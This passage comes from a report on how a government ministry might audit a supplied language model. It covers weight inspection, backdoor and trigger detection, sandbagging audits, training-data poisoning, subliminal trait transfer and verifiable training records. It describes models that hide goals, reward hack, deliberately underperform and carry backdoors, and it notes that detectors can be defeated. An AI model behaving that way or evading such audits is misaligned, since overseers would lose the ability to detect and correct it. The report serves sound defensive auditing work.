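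CrowdStrike's study was small by this standard. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a similar calculation for unpaired answers. By that kind of calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% takes about 410 independent answers per configuration. With 250, a search would miss a real rise of that size about four times in ten.

The table is for pairs that each use a different scenario, because repeating a scenario helps only up to a point. In Miller's example, collecting four answers per question halves the variance of a model's average score, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Several versions of one dispute should also count as a single scenario, as they do for Jensen and colleagues.

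The staff can check the test itself before they trust it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The ministry could request two sets of briefings with the same state's name in both. If the analysis finds a difference, something is wrong with the analysis. The method that the paper adapts, Kaplan's Calibrated Instrument (2026), also used positive controls, which are cases with a known effect. To create one, a colleague could secretly add an instruction to the system prompt to play down one state's forces. If the officers marking the briefings miss this slant, they would probably miss a supplier's. Because a small test can miss a real shift, the staff also have to decide in advance how small a difference must be for them to ignore it if they want to claim that the model treats two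 states alike.

A shift may also have a good explanation. Seven of the eight models Jensen and colleagues tested chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Four of the eight are American and four are Chinese, so the pattern can't be peculiar to one country's developers. The researchers note that such differences "may be strategically appropriate", which their test can't measure. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models were generally less likely to recommend intervention when advising China or Russia than the three other countries it compared. This tendency was not confined to one model, so finding it in a supplier's model need not indicate a foreign plot.

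Comparing the model with other suppliers' models would help. If the ministry's model recommends reinforcement 20 percentage points more often against one neighbour than against another, and other models show a gap of 5 points, the remaining 15 points need an explanation. The staff could also write files that give the two states identical forces, past conduct and other relevant details. There is then less reason for the advice to change with the name, although the model has still learned things about the real states that the files leave out.

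The clearest test changes a detail that should not affect the advice, just as mentioning Tibet should not have affected CrowdStrike's programming tasks. The staff might change the name of the officer who compiled the file, or mention the disputed border in an unrelated report. If the advice changes, nobody can defend the change as good strategy. But this test would miss a model that slants its advice only when it is assessing that border or that state.

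## What inspecting the weights adds

Questioning a model works best when testers can guess what might set off its bad behaviour. An agency that holds the weights can also record what the model computes as it processes a report, change the weights and observe the effect, or compare the model with one the agency trusts. It can prompt the model in any format, including formats that a supplier's API would reject.

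### What an auditor can do with the weights

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. After each layer, the model's working state for that token is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Researchers mostly mean these vectors when they talk about a model's internal activity, and an auditor who runs the model can save them.

To train a simple probe, the auditor collects vectors from prompts that have some property and from prompts that lack it, then subtracts one average from the other:

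w = average of h (with the property) − average of h (without it)

Here h is the vector for a prompt's last token. To score a new prompt, the auditor multiplies its h by w, number by number, and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the property is present. The method takes little compute, but the auditor has to choose the property in advance and find examples of it.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each vector of the model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary too, and needs no labelled examples. Researchers call the items features and infer what each one represents from the text that activates it. For example, features about regulation might be active in a model with a secret interest in AI policy even when nobody has asked about regulation. An auditor can also steer a model by adding a vector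 to its activity, perhaps one that makes honest answers more likely.

Other methods work on the whole model. The auditor can fine-tune it on a few good answers to see whether it has been suppressing an ability. If the supplier started from a public model, the auditor can subtract the original weights from the new ones and study the difference. A program can also use gradients, as Casper and colleagues recommend, to search for inputs that produce bad behaviour.

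### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They gave a model the goal of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored (reward hacking) and trained it to conceal this goal. Four teams investigated without knowing the goal, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

The game showed that teams can find a concealed objective. But it included no harmless models, so it could not measure the rate of false alarms. With only four teams and one model, it also could not measure precisely how much any single tool contributed.

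AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' set of 56 models with planted behaviours, is better suited to measuring this because its automated auditor gets one extra tool at a time. Five of the tools use the model's internal activity. These raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained with documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations instead. On models given the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

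A tool can lower the success rate by wasting the auditor's time on false leads. Steering models towards honesty cut the overall rate from 35.5% to 22.3% because the steered models often reported faults they did not have.

Sparse autoencoders helped the auditor identify some behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor identified this in one of 16 runs on a version of the model when it relied on conversation alone, and in eight when autoencoder features about AI governance prompted its questions. But two of the tools that only questioned the model succeeded in 15.

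In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. These were a direct clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and did not form the right hypothesis.

The auditor in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a better one might have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable models may make better use of such tools. An analyst who knows the border region might also recognise the importance of a feature that a general-purpose auditor would ignore.

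AuditBench's most successful tool has the model continue fragments of text. It does not examine internal activity, but anyone who holds the weights can use it. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with weaker training against confessing. It probably worked so well there because the models had learned their behaviour from the same kind of text and reproduced something like it when continuing a fragment. Much of what the weights contributed was therefore indirect evidence about the training data.

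### Finding deliberate underperformance

A model might also perform worse than it can, which is known as sandbagging. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could detect this, and its game did include harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed at full ability, but the red team could give any of the five models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

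A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to decide which models were underperforming. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes to detect deception, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and labelling all three harmless ones as underperforming. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

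The probes did better than the transcripts, correctly indicating deception in one of the underperforming models across many tests. But some of the odd habits also triggered the probes, and the team struggled to decide how much to trust them.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. The team classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance is easier than detecting it.

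For some of the ministry's work, removing any deliberate underperformance would be enough, even without confirming that it existed. The crisis staff could fine-tune the model on a few cases where experts have marked the six most important reports, then use the improved version. The examples would have to come from the tasks where the model underperformed, because training on tasks where a model was already performing at full ability did not restore its performance on the others. A model that underperformed only on border reports would need examples about the border. The choice between reinforcing, waiting and negotiating also has no correct answer to train on, so fine-tuning on the experts' recommendations would mostly teach the model to agree with them.

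### Detecting a backdoor when it activates

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained probes to detect when the backdoored models from the company's "Sleeper Agents" study were about to misbehave. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Some of the probes learned from general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger.

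Later work tested probes on more varied backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme's evaluators trained probes on 40 language models, using prompts with and without the triggers. The average AUROC was 93.5% when they used the best layer for each backdoor.

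The result depended mostly on when the backdoor produced the attacker's text. The average was 99.8% if the model had learned to produce it immediately after the trigger, but fell to 86.5% if the text could come at any later point. A ministry's briefing would resemble the harder case, because the trigger might appear in one report among hundreds and affect a conclusion written two pages later.

A probe of this kind can't find a trigger during acceptance testing, because it has nothing to detect until the model encounters the trigger. But the ministry could leave it running on real work as an alarm. If the alarm threshold lets through 99% of harmless requests, a thousand questions a year would produce about ten false alarms, few enough for staff to investigate by hand. They would still have to estimate how many real cases the probe misses, with no examples of the backdoor to test it on.

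Detecting a backdoor's trigger also doesn't always show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a certain phrase. Features from sparse autoencoders distinguished prompts with the phrase from other prompts almost perfectly, but switching off a feature that detected the phrase did not necessarily stop the language switch. Changing other features, in the running state that passes from layer to layer, could stop it.

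The researchers in that study knew the trigger. Evaluators in the TrojAI programme also knew theirs, the word "playfully", but could not establish that a sparse autoencoder had learned any feature for it.

### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

TrojAI began in 2020 and asked research teams to tell whether models they had not seen before were clean or backdoored. The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It worked best on small models when the teams had other models for reference, and was much less reliable on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off bad behaviour. It needs more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it probably the most successful approach in the programme.

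In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams reached an AUROC of 100%. All the backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on twelve models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did no better than guessing. This weakness matters because an attacker who wants to influence a ministry over several years might be content with a backdoor that works half the time.

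False alarms were a persistent problem. A model with no backdoor can still learn a misleading shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may find an input that exploits the shortcut and report a backdoor. Such a report may still help the ministry, because an accidental weakness can also distort a briefing.

Reese and colleagues say that traditional detection methods have become "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public contest in which gradient-guided searches recovered triggers about as well as sampling sentences at random.

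A group at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings, and the output often includes text from the poisoned examples.
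2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in the output.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the added words, meaning that the model hardly uses them when it processes the prompt. The output also becomes less random, and it differs from what the model would otherwise have written.
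4. It ranks the candidates and classifies the model as backdoored or clean.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger phrase, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor, and in some models a single token was enough.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, as AI News (2026) reports. In 41 of them, the trigger always produced the same sentence, and the scanner caught 36. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. By the method used earlier for acceptance tests, 13 clean results put a 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate of

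1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

An agency that scanned fifty harmless models might therefore still see as many as ten false alarms.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response and has more difficulty when the responses vary. The scanner may also miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that a developer inserts to mark a model as its own. According to AI News, it may also miss triggers that change or depend on context.

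The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

The scanner is therefore most useful against crude attacks, which an agency should still rule out. The attack the ministry fears most is more like the cases the scanner handles badly. A subject, such as one particular border, might trigger it, and it would slightly change the emphasis of text that varies every time.

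Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from a model's internal activity. They assumed that the auditor already knew what the bad behaviour was, which made the task considerably easier. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but still failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a model with a clean one

If a supplier built its model by fine-tuning a public one, the auditor can look for the trigger in what the fine-tuning changed. Khilar's method subtracts the original weights from the new ones and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Rankings from two unrelated, harmless versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores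 in at least five harmless versions:

z = (score in the suspect model − average score in harmless versions) / standard deviation in harmless versions

After discarding punctuation and fragments of words, the method takes the token with the highest z as the best candidate. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. On two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. A related test for whether a backdoor is present raised no false alarms on six clean models, but it wrongly flagged two of them when it didn't adjust for the overall size of the changes.

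Finding the trigger word did not make the model safe. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method detects changes associated with the backdoor, but the mechanism appears to lie partly in weights the method did not examine.

Haselhorst and colleagues do not need the exact original. They take a public model they believe to be clean, possibly from another family, and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour without the hidden part. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of prompts and measures how far apart their vectors are, adding up the distances over the layers:

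score = Σ ‖h(copy) − h(suspect)‖

The prompts with the highest scores show where the suspect is doing something that the copy did not learn.

One of their test models resembles the problem the ministry faces. It favoured redistributing wealth only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Prompts that met both conditions were about seven standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts on a variant of the score that compares only the vectors' directions, and prompts that nearly met them were almost four above it. The auditor therefore wouldn't have to find the exact combination, because prompts close to it also score unusually high.

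They then ranked 518 groups of prompts on different subjects to see whether the backdoor would show up in the top ten. The method scored 0.32 for this model, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order would score 0.02. An auditor reading the top ten would find some relevant subjects among several irrelevant ones. Haselhorst and colleagues had added a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain some. The ministry could use its own reports, which would probably cover the subjects an attacker cares about.

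Some differences between two models will rank highest even when the supplied model is clean, so someone has to judge whether they are suspicious. The models may also differ on a subject because one contains more information about it.

Developers who know how an internal detector works can sometimes train a model to defeat it.

### How far results on planted flaws carry over

In nearly all of these studies, researchers planted the flaw themselves, usually by briefly fine-tuning a public model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such flaws may be unusually easy to find, citing evidence that this training changes only a small and easily interpreted part of a model's internal activity. Good laboratory results could therefore make an agency too confident in its auditors.

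The best reply is that attackers also plant flaws. Someone who downloads a public model, adds a backdoor and uploads it under a similar name has much the same means as the researchers, and probably leaves similar traces. Researchers have also deliberately made their models harder to audit. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team's models may be harder to detect than ones that learned to underperform by accident.

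Some methods have also found behaviour that the researchers didn't plant. Haselhorst and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, for political censorship. The top-ten ranking reached 0.49 on one version of their score, compared with 0.01 for a random order. Only two of the 518 groups were relevant, so this single case is encouraging but doesn't establish a reliable success rate.

The case for inspecting the weights is convincing when an outsider has tampered with a known model, but less so when the suspect is the supplier. A supplier can spread harmful material throughout training instead of adding it at the end, and it doesn't have to publish any version from before the change. Mathematical proofs also show that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide some backdoors from any practical inspection.

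### What an agency would need

The ministry would first need people who can do this work. In the UK game, the blue team spent 48 person-hours on each of five models, after preparing most of its methods. Its members were specialists, but they still got most of the answers wrong. The ministry would also need officials who can judge the specialists' evidence, since the team had trouble making its probe results clear enough to rely on.

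Larger models take more computing power to inspect. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory requires two processors with 80 gigabytes each. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 such processors. Fine-tuning all the weights can take several times as much memory, though adjusting only a small part of them takes less. Most of the inspection methods have never been tested on models anywhere near that size.

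| Study | Size of the models, in weights | What the auditors needed besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Mostly under 1 billion | The original model and at least five harmless fine-tuned versions |
| Reese and colleagues | Up to about 7 billion | For weight analysis, reference models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 7 billion for the backdoors they made themselves | A clean public model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts |
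| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion | A general set of prompts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 70 billion in the main tests | For feature analysis, a sparse autoencoder already trained on the model |
| Taylor and colleagues | 70 billion for the underperforming models | A weaker model known to be harmless, and correct answers for fine-tuning |

A clean model for comparison may be hard to get. The version of Llama that CrowdStrike tested, which was further trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, is easier to check because an auditor can compare it with Meta's original. For DeepSeek's own models, the obvious comparison is an earlier DeepSeek version. If someone had poisoned the pre-training data, that version would contain the flaw too, and subtracting one set of weights from the other could remove the evidence.

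The weights of the strongest commercial models are rarely available. Microsoft notes that its scanner can't examine a model available only through an API. The ministry could download GLM-5.2 or OpenAI's gpt-oss and try most of these methods. For a closed model such as GPT-5, it would probably have to negotiate for the remote or on-site access that Casper and colleagues suggest, and the supplier would have to agree to the particular analyses the auditors want to run.

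## What access to training data and records adds

AuditBench's most successful tool worked largely because it made models write text resembling their training data. An agency with access to the training data and records can read the data directly and find out who chose it, which answers the developer rewarded, and how the model behaved before each change.

### What the supplier could show

Training access can cover several kinds of material. Each could reveal something that is hard or impossible to recover from the weights.

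| Material | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Poisoned web pages, or coverage of a border that comes almost entirely from one state's media |
| Fine-tuning data | Example briefings that consistently play down one side's forces |
| Reward signals (the scores for the model's answers during training, and the instructions behind them) | A grader that gave slanted answers higher marks |
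| Training code | A step that adds or removes documents on a chosen subject |
| Logs | A fine-tuning run missing from the supplier's own description |
| Intermediate versions of the model | When a behaviour first appeared |
| Interviews with staff | Who asked for a change, and why |

Access to reward signals is useful because much of a modern model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. If the grader's instructions favour calm language about one state, an auditor who has them could see this in a minute. Testers without them would have to infer the preference by comparing hundreds or thousands of paired briefings on different states.

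Such records might also show why DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned Tibet, which CrowdStrike could not determine. If graders had marked down every sympathetic reference to Tibet, the bad code could be a side effect of political training. Training examples that paired Tibet with deliberately insecure code would suggest sabotage.

Intermediate versions of a model let an auditor trace a fault to a stage of training. Suppose the crisis staff's paired briefings reveal a slant, and the supplier has saved a thousand versions of the model. The auditor tests the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. If the slant persisted once it appeared, about ten rounds will find the two neighbouring versions between which it arose. The auditor might still need a program to search the data used between them. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model on which R1 was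 built, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, and a thousandth of that is nearly 15 billion. The method also requires a fault that testers can already produce, so it can't trace a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

### How little poisoned data is enough

Even a complete archive of a model's training data would not settle whether the model can be trusted, partly because an attacker needs to poison very few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest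 models had more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would mean that larger models need more poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-weight model learned from 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

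250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, an official who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding a poisoned one. The official would need to read about 1.9 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one, based on the 3/n rule from acceptance testing. At five minutes each, that would take one full-time reader nearly eighty years. For a training set the size of DeepSeek-V3-Base's, the sample would have to be about 106 million documents. That figure assumes that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough for so large a model, which Souly and colleagues did not test.

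The main backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested made the model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. A minister would notice gibberish at once. They got similar results with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and with one that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. They did not try anything as subtle as slanting a briefing, and they say that more complex behaviour might need more data. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The result undermines the idea that poisoned documents must make up a large share of the training data to matter, but it does not show that 250 of them are generally enough to corrupt a commercial model.

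The number of poisoned examples also largely determined whether the attack worked in fine-tuning, even when the researchers raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of an older model, T5, in which as few as 100 poisoned examples gave chosen words and phrases a negative tone. This attack is closer to what the ministry fears, since one of those phrases could be the name of a state.

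A program can read every document in the archive rather than a sample, but someone has to tell it what to look for. It could easily find gibberish, and if the agency already suspects a particular trigger phrase, staff can search for it and read the results. Looking for anything suspicious is much harder. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that flag unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. The test set had 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones. Most of the set-ups caught none of the poisoned examples. The best missed the majority and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean catching every poisoned example with no false alarms. These examples were designed to extract private data, so filters might do better or worse against a backdoor.

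Finding poisoned training data doesn't repair the model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) warns that the remedy may be to retrain the model from scratch. The ministry would then have to wait for a new model or choose another supplier.

### Data that looks harmless

Someone reviewing the training data could also examine every harmful example and see nothing wrong with it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a student model only on sequences of numbers written by a teacher model that preferred owls. Afterwards the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

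Worse traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had learned to write insecure code and become broadly misaligned, meaning that it sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the comparison models. The rate was about 8% when the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and the researchers kept only those that were correct and looked innocent.

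The teacher passes a trait to the student only if both start from the same base model, or from two that behave very similarly. Cloud and colleagues proved that if both start with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a small step of training the student to imitate the teacher on any text will almost always move the student in the teacher's direction. The owl preference did not pass between different base models. Putting the number sequences in a model's prompt instead of training on them also had no effect, which suggests that an auditor can't expose the signal by asking another model to read the data.

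Developers often meet this condition because they use one version of a model to write training data for the next. For example, according to quotations from DeepSeek collected by Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek built both R1 and an earlier model, R1-Zero, on V3-Base, and R1's fine-tuning data included answers from R1-Zero that human annotators had edited. There is no evidence that any hidden trait passed from R1-Zero to R1, but an auditor who wanted to rule it out would learn more from testing R1-Zero than from reading its answers in the training data.

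How much an agency should worry about this is disputed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models with published weights and found the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect also depended on context. In one experiment, a student model named the wolf in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% with no system prompt. These results can't fully explain the original ones, because Cloud and colleagues ran many of their experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that works.

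The original study tested simple traits, which its researchers acknowledge as a limitation, according to Nature Asia. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) found that a backdoor can also pass partly from a teacher model to a student. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that received only number sequences from the teacher did the same for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. The teacher and student again had the same base model.

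Filtering training data does not reliably stop poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven data-level defences, and none consistently stopped its attack, even when the filter had a full description of it. Audits of the finished model sometimes succeeded, though less often when the behaviour had a trigger. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and the attack's strength depended on the poisoned share. The attack is therefore more of a danger from a supplier or data contractor, who can control a whole dataset, than from a stranger who publishes a few web pages.

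A training archive that looks clean is weaker evidence than it seems. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where data and models came from, as well as how the models behave. For data written by a model, the ministry would want to know which model wrote it, what that model had learned from, and whether it shares a base model with the supplied one.

### How to tell whether the records are real

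A supplier that had poisoned its own model could give an agency a cleaned copy of the training data. To prevent this, the supplier has to lock its records during training so that it can't change them later without being noticed.

The usual tool is a hash chain. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger of this kind. Before training starts, the developer records one hash for the list of documents and another for the starting weights. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, it adds an entry with the documents used and a hash of the new weights. Every entry also goes into a running hash:

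hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entry t)

Here H is the hash function and hₜ is the chain's value after entry t. Each value depends on all the earlier entries, so altering the entry for step 40 changes every hash from that point on.

The hash chain alone doesn't stop a developer from inventing a new history and hashing that. The protection comes from giving an early hash to someone outside the company, such as the ministry or a regulator, before there is any reason to falsify the record. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* lists documents by identifier, so the ministry would also want hashes of the text unless the identifiers are computed from it.

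A fuller record would also cover how the model was trained. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists the versions of the datasets and code, the software environment, the training settings, the type of processor and a checksum of the logs. The developer signs these claims and ties them to the exact file it delivers. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that trains a model and automatically produces a signed list of what went into it. The system does not let users run their own code during training, because they might use it to falsify the list. That restriction would be hard to apply at a large AI company, where researchers run their own code all the time. The paper calls its system a reference architecture, not a production-ready service.

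Signed records still depend on whoever feeds information into them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the idea of a proof of training data, which would convince an outsider that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. Their developer hands over the data, the code, the settings and a series of saved versions, and the verifier then checks them in several ways:

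1. A hash of the whole dataset sets the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. If a dishonest developer alters a single document, the order changes completely and no longer fits the saved versions.
2. The verifier tests for recent memory. A model predicts text unusually well just after learning from it, so the verifier compares its error on documents from the latest stretch of training with its error on text it has never seen. If there is no difference, the developer probably invented that stretch.
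3. The verifier looks for saved versions that differ suspiciously from their neighbours, and repeats a few stretches of training to see whether the results match.

Repeating every developer's training in full would take a government as much computing power as all the developers use together. The new tests take about 1.3% of the computing power of the original training when the verifier checks one document in a hundred, not counting any stretches of training the verifier repeats. Choi and colleagues tried the tests on models of up to a billion weights, and the tests detected invented versions of the model and datasets from which the developer had secretly left out documents.

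Secret additions to the training data are harder to detect, and they are what the ministry fears. A verifier can't test whether the model memorized a document the verifier doesn't know about. Repeating a stretch of training can expose an addition, but Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the training data there is the model's own answers, produced during training. For a model like R1, this leaves unchecked one of the training stages that most affect how it answers.

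A newer system comes closer. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, take a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, add it to a signed chain, and replay a random selection of steps exactly. Training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory in their largest test, on a model with two billion weights. If a developer secretly changes k steps, and each step has a probability p of being replayed, the chance that a replay catches at least one of them is

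1 − (1 − p)^k

If each training step has a 1% chance of being replayed, replay would detect tampering about 92% of the time when 250 steps were altered, but only about 10% of the time when ten were. The fingerprints are meant to make small, hidden changes harder. In the practical version, both checks rely on a sealed program running on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or modify it. A company acting alone might find it difficult to do either, but a ministry worried about a foreign intelligence service has less reason to accept the assumption.

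Zero-knowledge proofs would remove much of this need for trust. They let a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, so the supplier could keep its data and weights secret. Liu and Sharma call such methods usually too slow to be practical, citing a system that needs a little under a second per training step for a model with only ten million weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says researchers are only beginning to define and prototype proofs of training. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), fine-tuning is the natural place to start because only a small added part changes while the large base model stays fixed.

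*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids that computation by proving a model's test score instead. The developer first commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the operations covered in the paper took 131 seconds to prove and under half a second to check. This could give the ministry a trustworthy score for a model it isn't allowed to see, but it reveals nothing about the training data, and the score can miss the same problems as any other acceptance test.

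Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the listed data produced the model. If that data included 250 web pages poisoned by an outsider, the log would list them with correct hashes and every check would pass. Accurate records are more useful once someone has found the poisoned text. When someone admits to planting text, as Pliny the Liberator did, a supplier with good records can search for it and tell its customers which versions of the model were trained on it.

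### Who can see the records today

Few outsiders can see any of this material for the strongest commercial models. Stanford CRFM scored DeepSeek on what it tells the public, and DeepSeek earned four points on the first fifteen questions, which were all about data. It earned two for describing the data it generated with models and why it did so, and two for describing in general terms how it filters data. It scored zero on naming its public datasets, web crawler, licensed sources and the people who produce or label its data. A user had asked for the crawler's name on DeepSeek's public code page and received no reply.

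DeepSeek also scored zero on disclosing the instructions it gives to those people. Such records might explain R1's behaviour on Tibet. DeepSeek says that V3-Base was trained only on web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it did not intend to collect. The developer itself therefore does not fully know what shaped its model. These scores measure public disclosure, and a government customer might be able to negotiate for more.

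Anyone can get close to full training access for some research models. The non-profit EleutherAI publishes the code, the intermediate versions and the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models, which is why Choi and colleagues and Souly and colleagues used them. But the Pythia model that Souly and colleagues used has 6.9 billion weights and dates from 2023, and no ministry would choose it to advise a crisis staff.

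Official arrangements in the United States don't yet give agencies access to suppliers' training data and records. Under M-26-04, civilian agencies request documentation that falls well short of the data itself. NIST has announced that CAISI signed a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit known for software that lets outsiders analyse data without taking a copy. Such software could ease suppliers' worries about trade secrets. But OpenMined doesn't build the models that agencies buy, so the agreement doesn't provide access to any supplier's records unless the supplier also agrees.

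If the ministry can negotiate access to only part of the record, it should probably ask first for the fine-tuning data and the instructions to graders. Some of this material is small enough to read. DeepSeek says it collected only thousands of examples for R1's first fine-tuning stage, and one analyst could read 5,000 examples in about ten weeks at five minutes each. For pre-training data, the ministry could ask for hashes fixed before training ends, the right to search the data for particular phrases, and a list of the models that wrote any of the text.

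## Whether the model that was tested is the model that answers

Acceptance tests, inspections and training records all cover one model in one set-up. The model later used to brief a minister in a crisis may be a different one, or may be set up differently.

### How the two come apart

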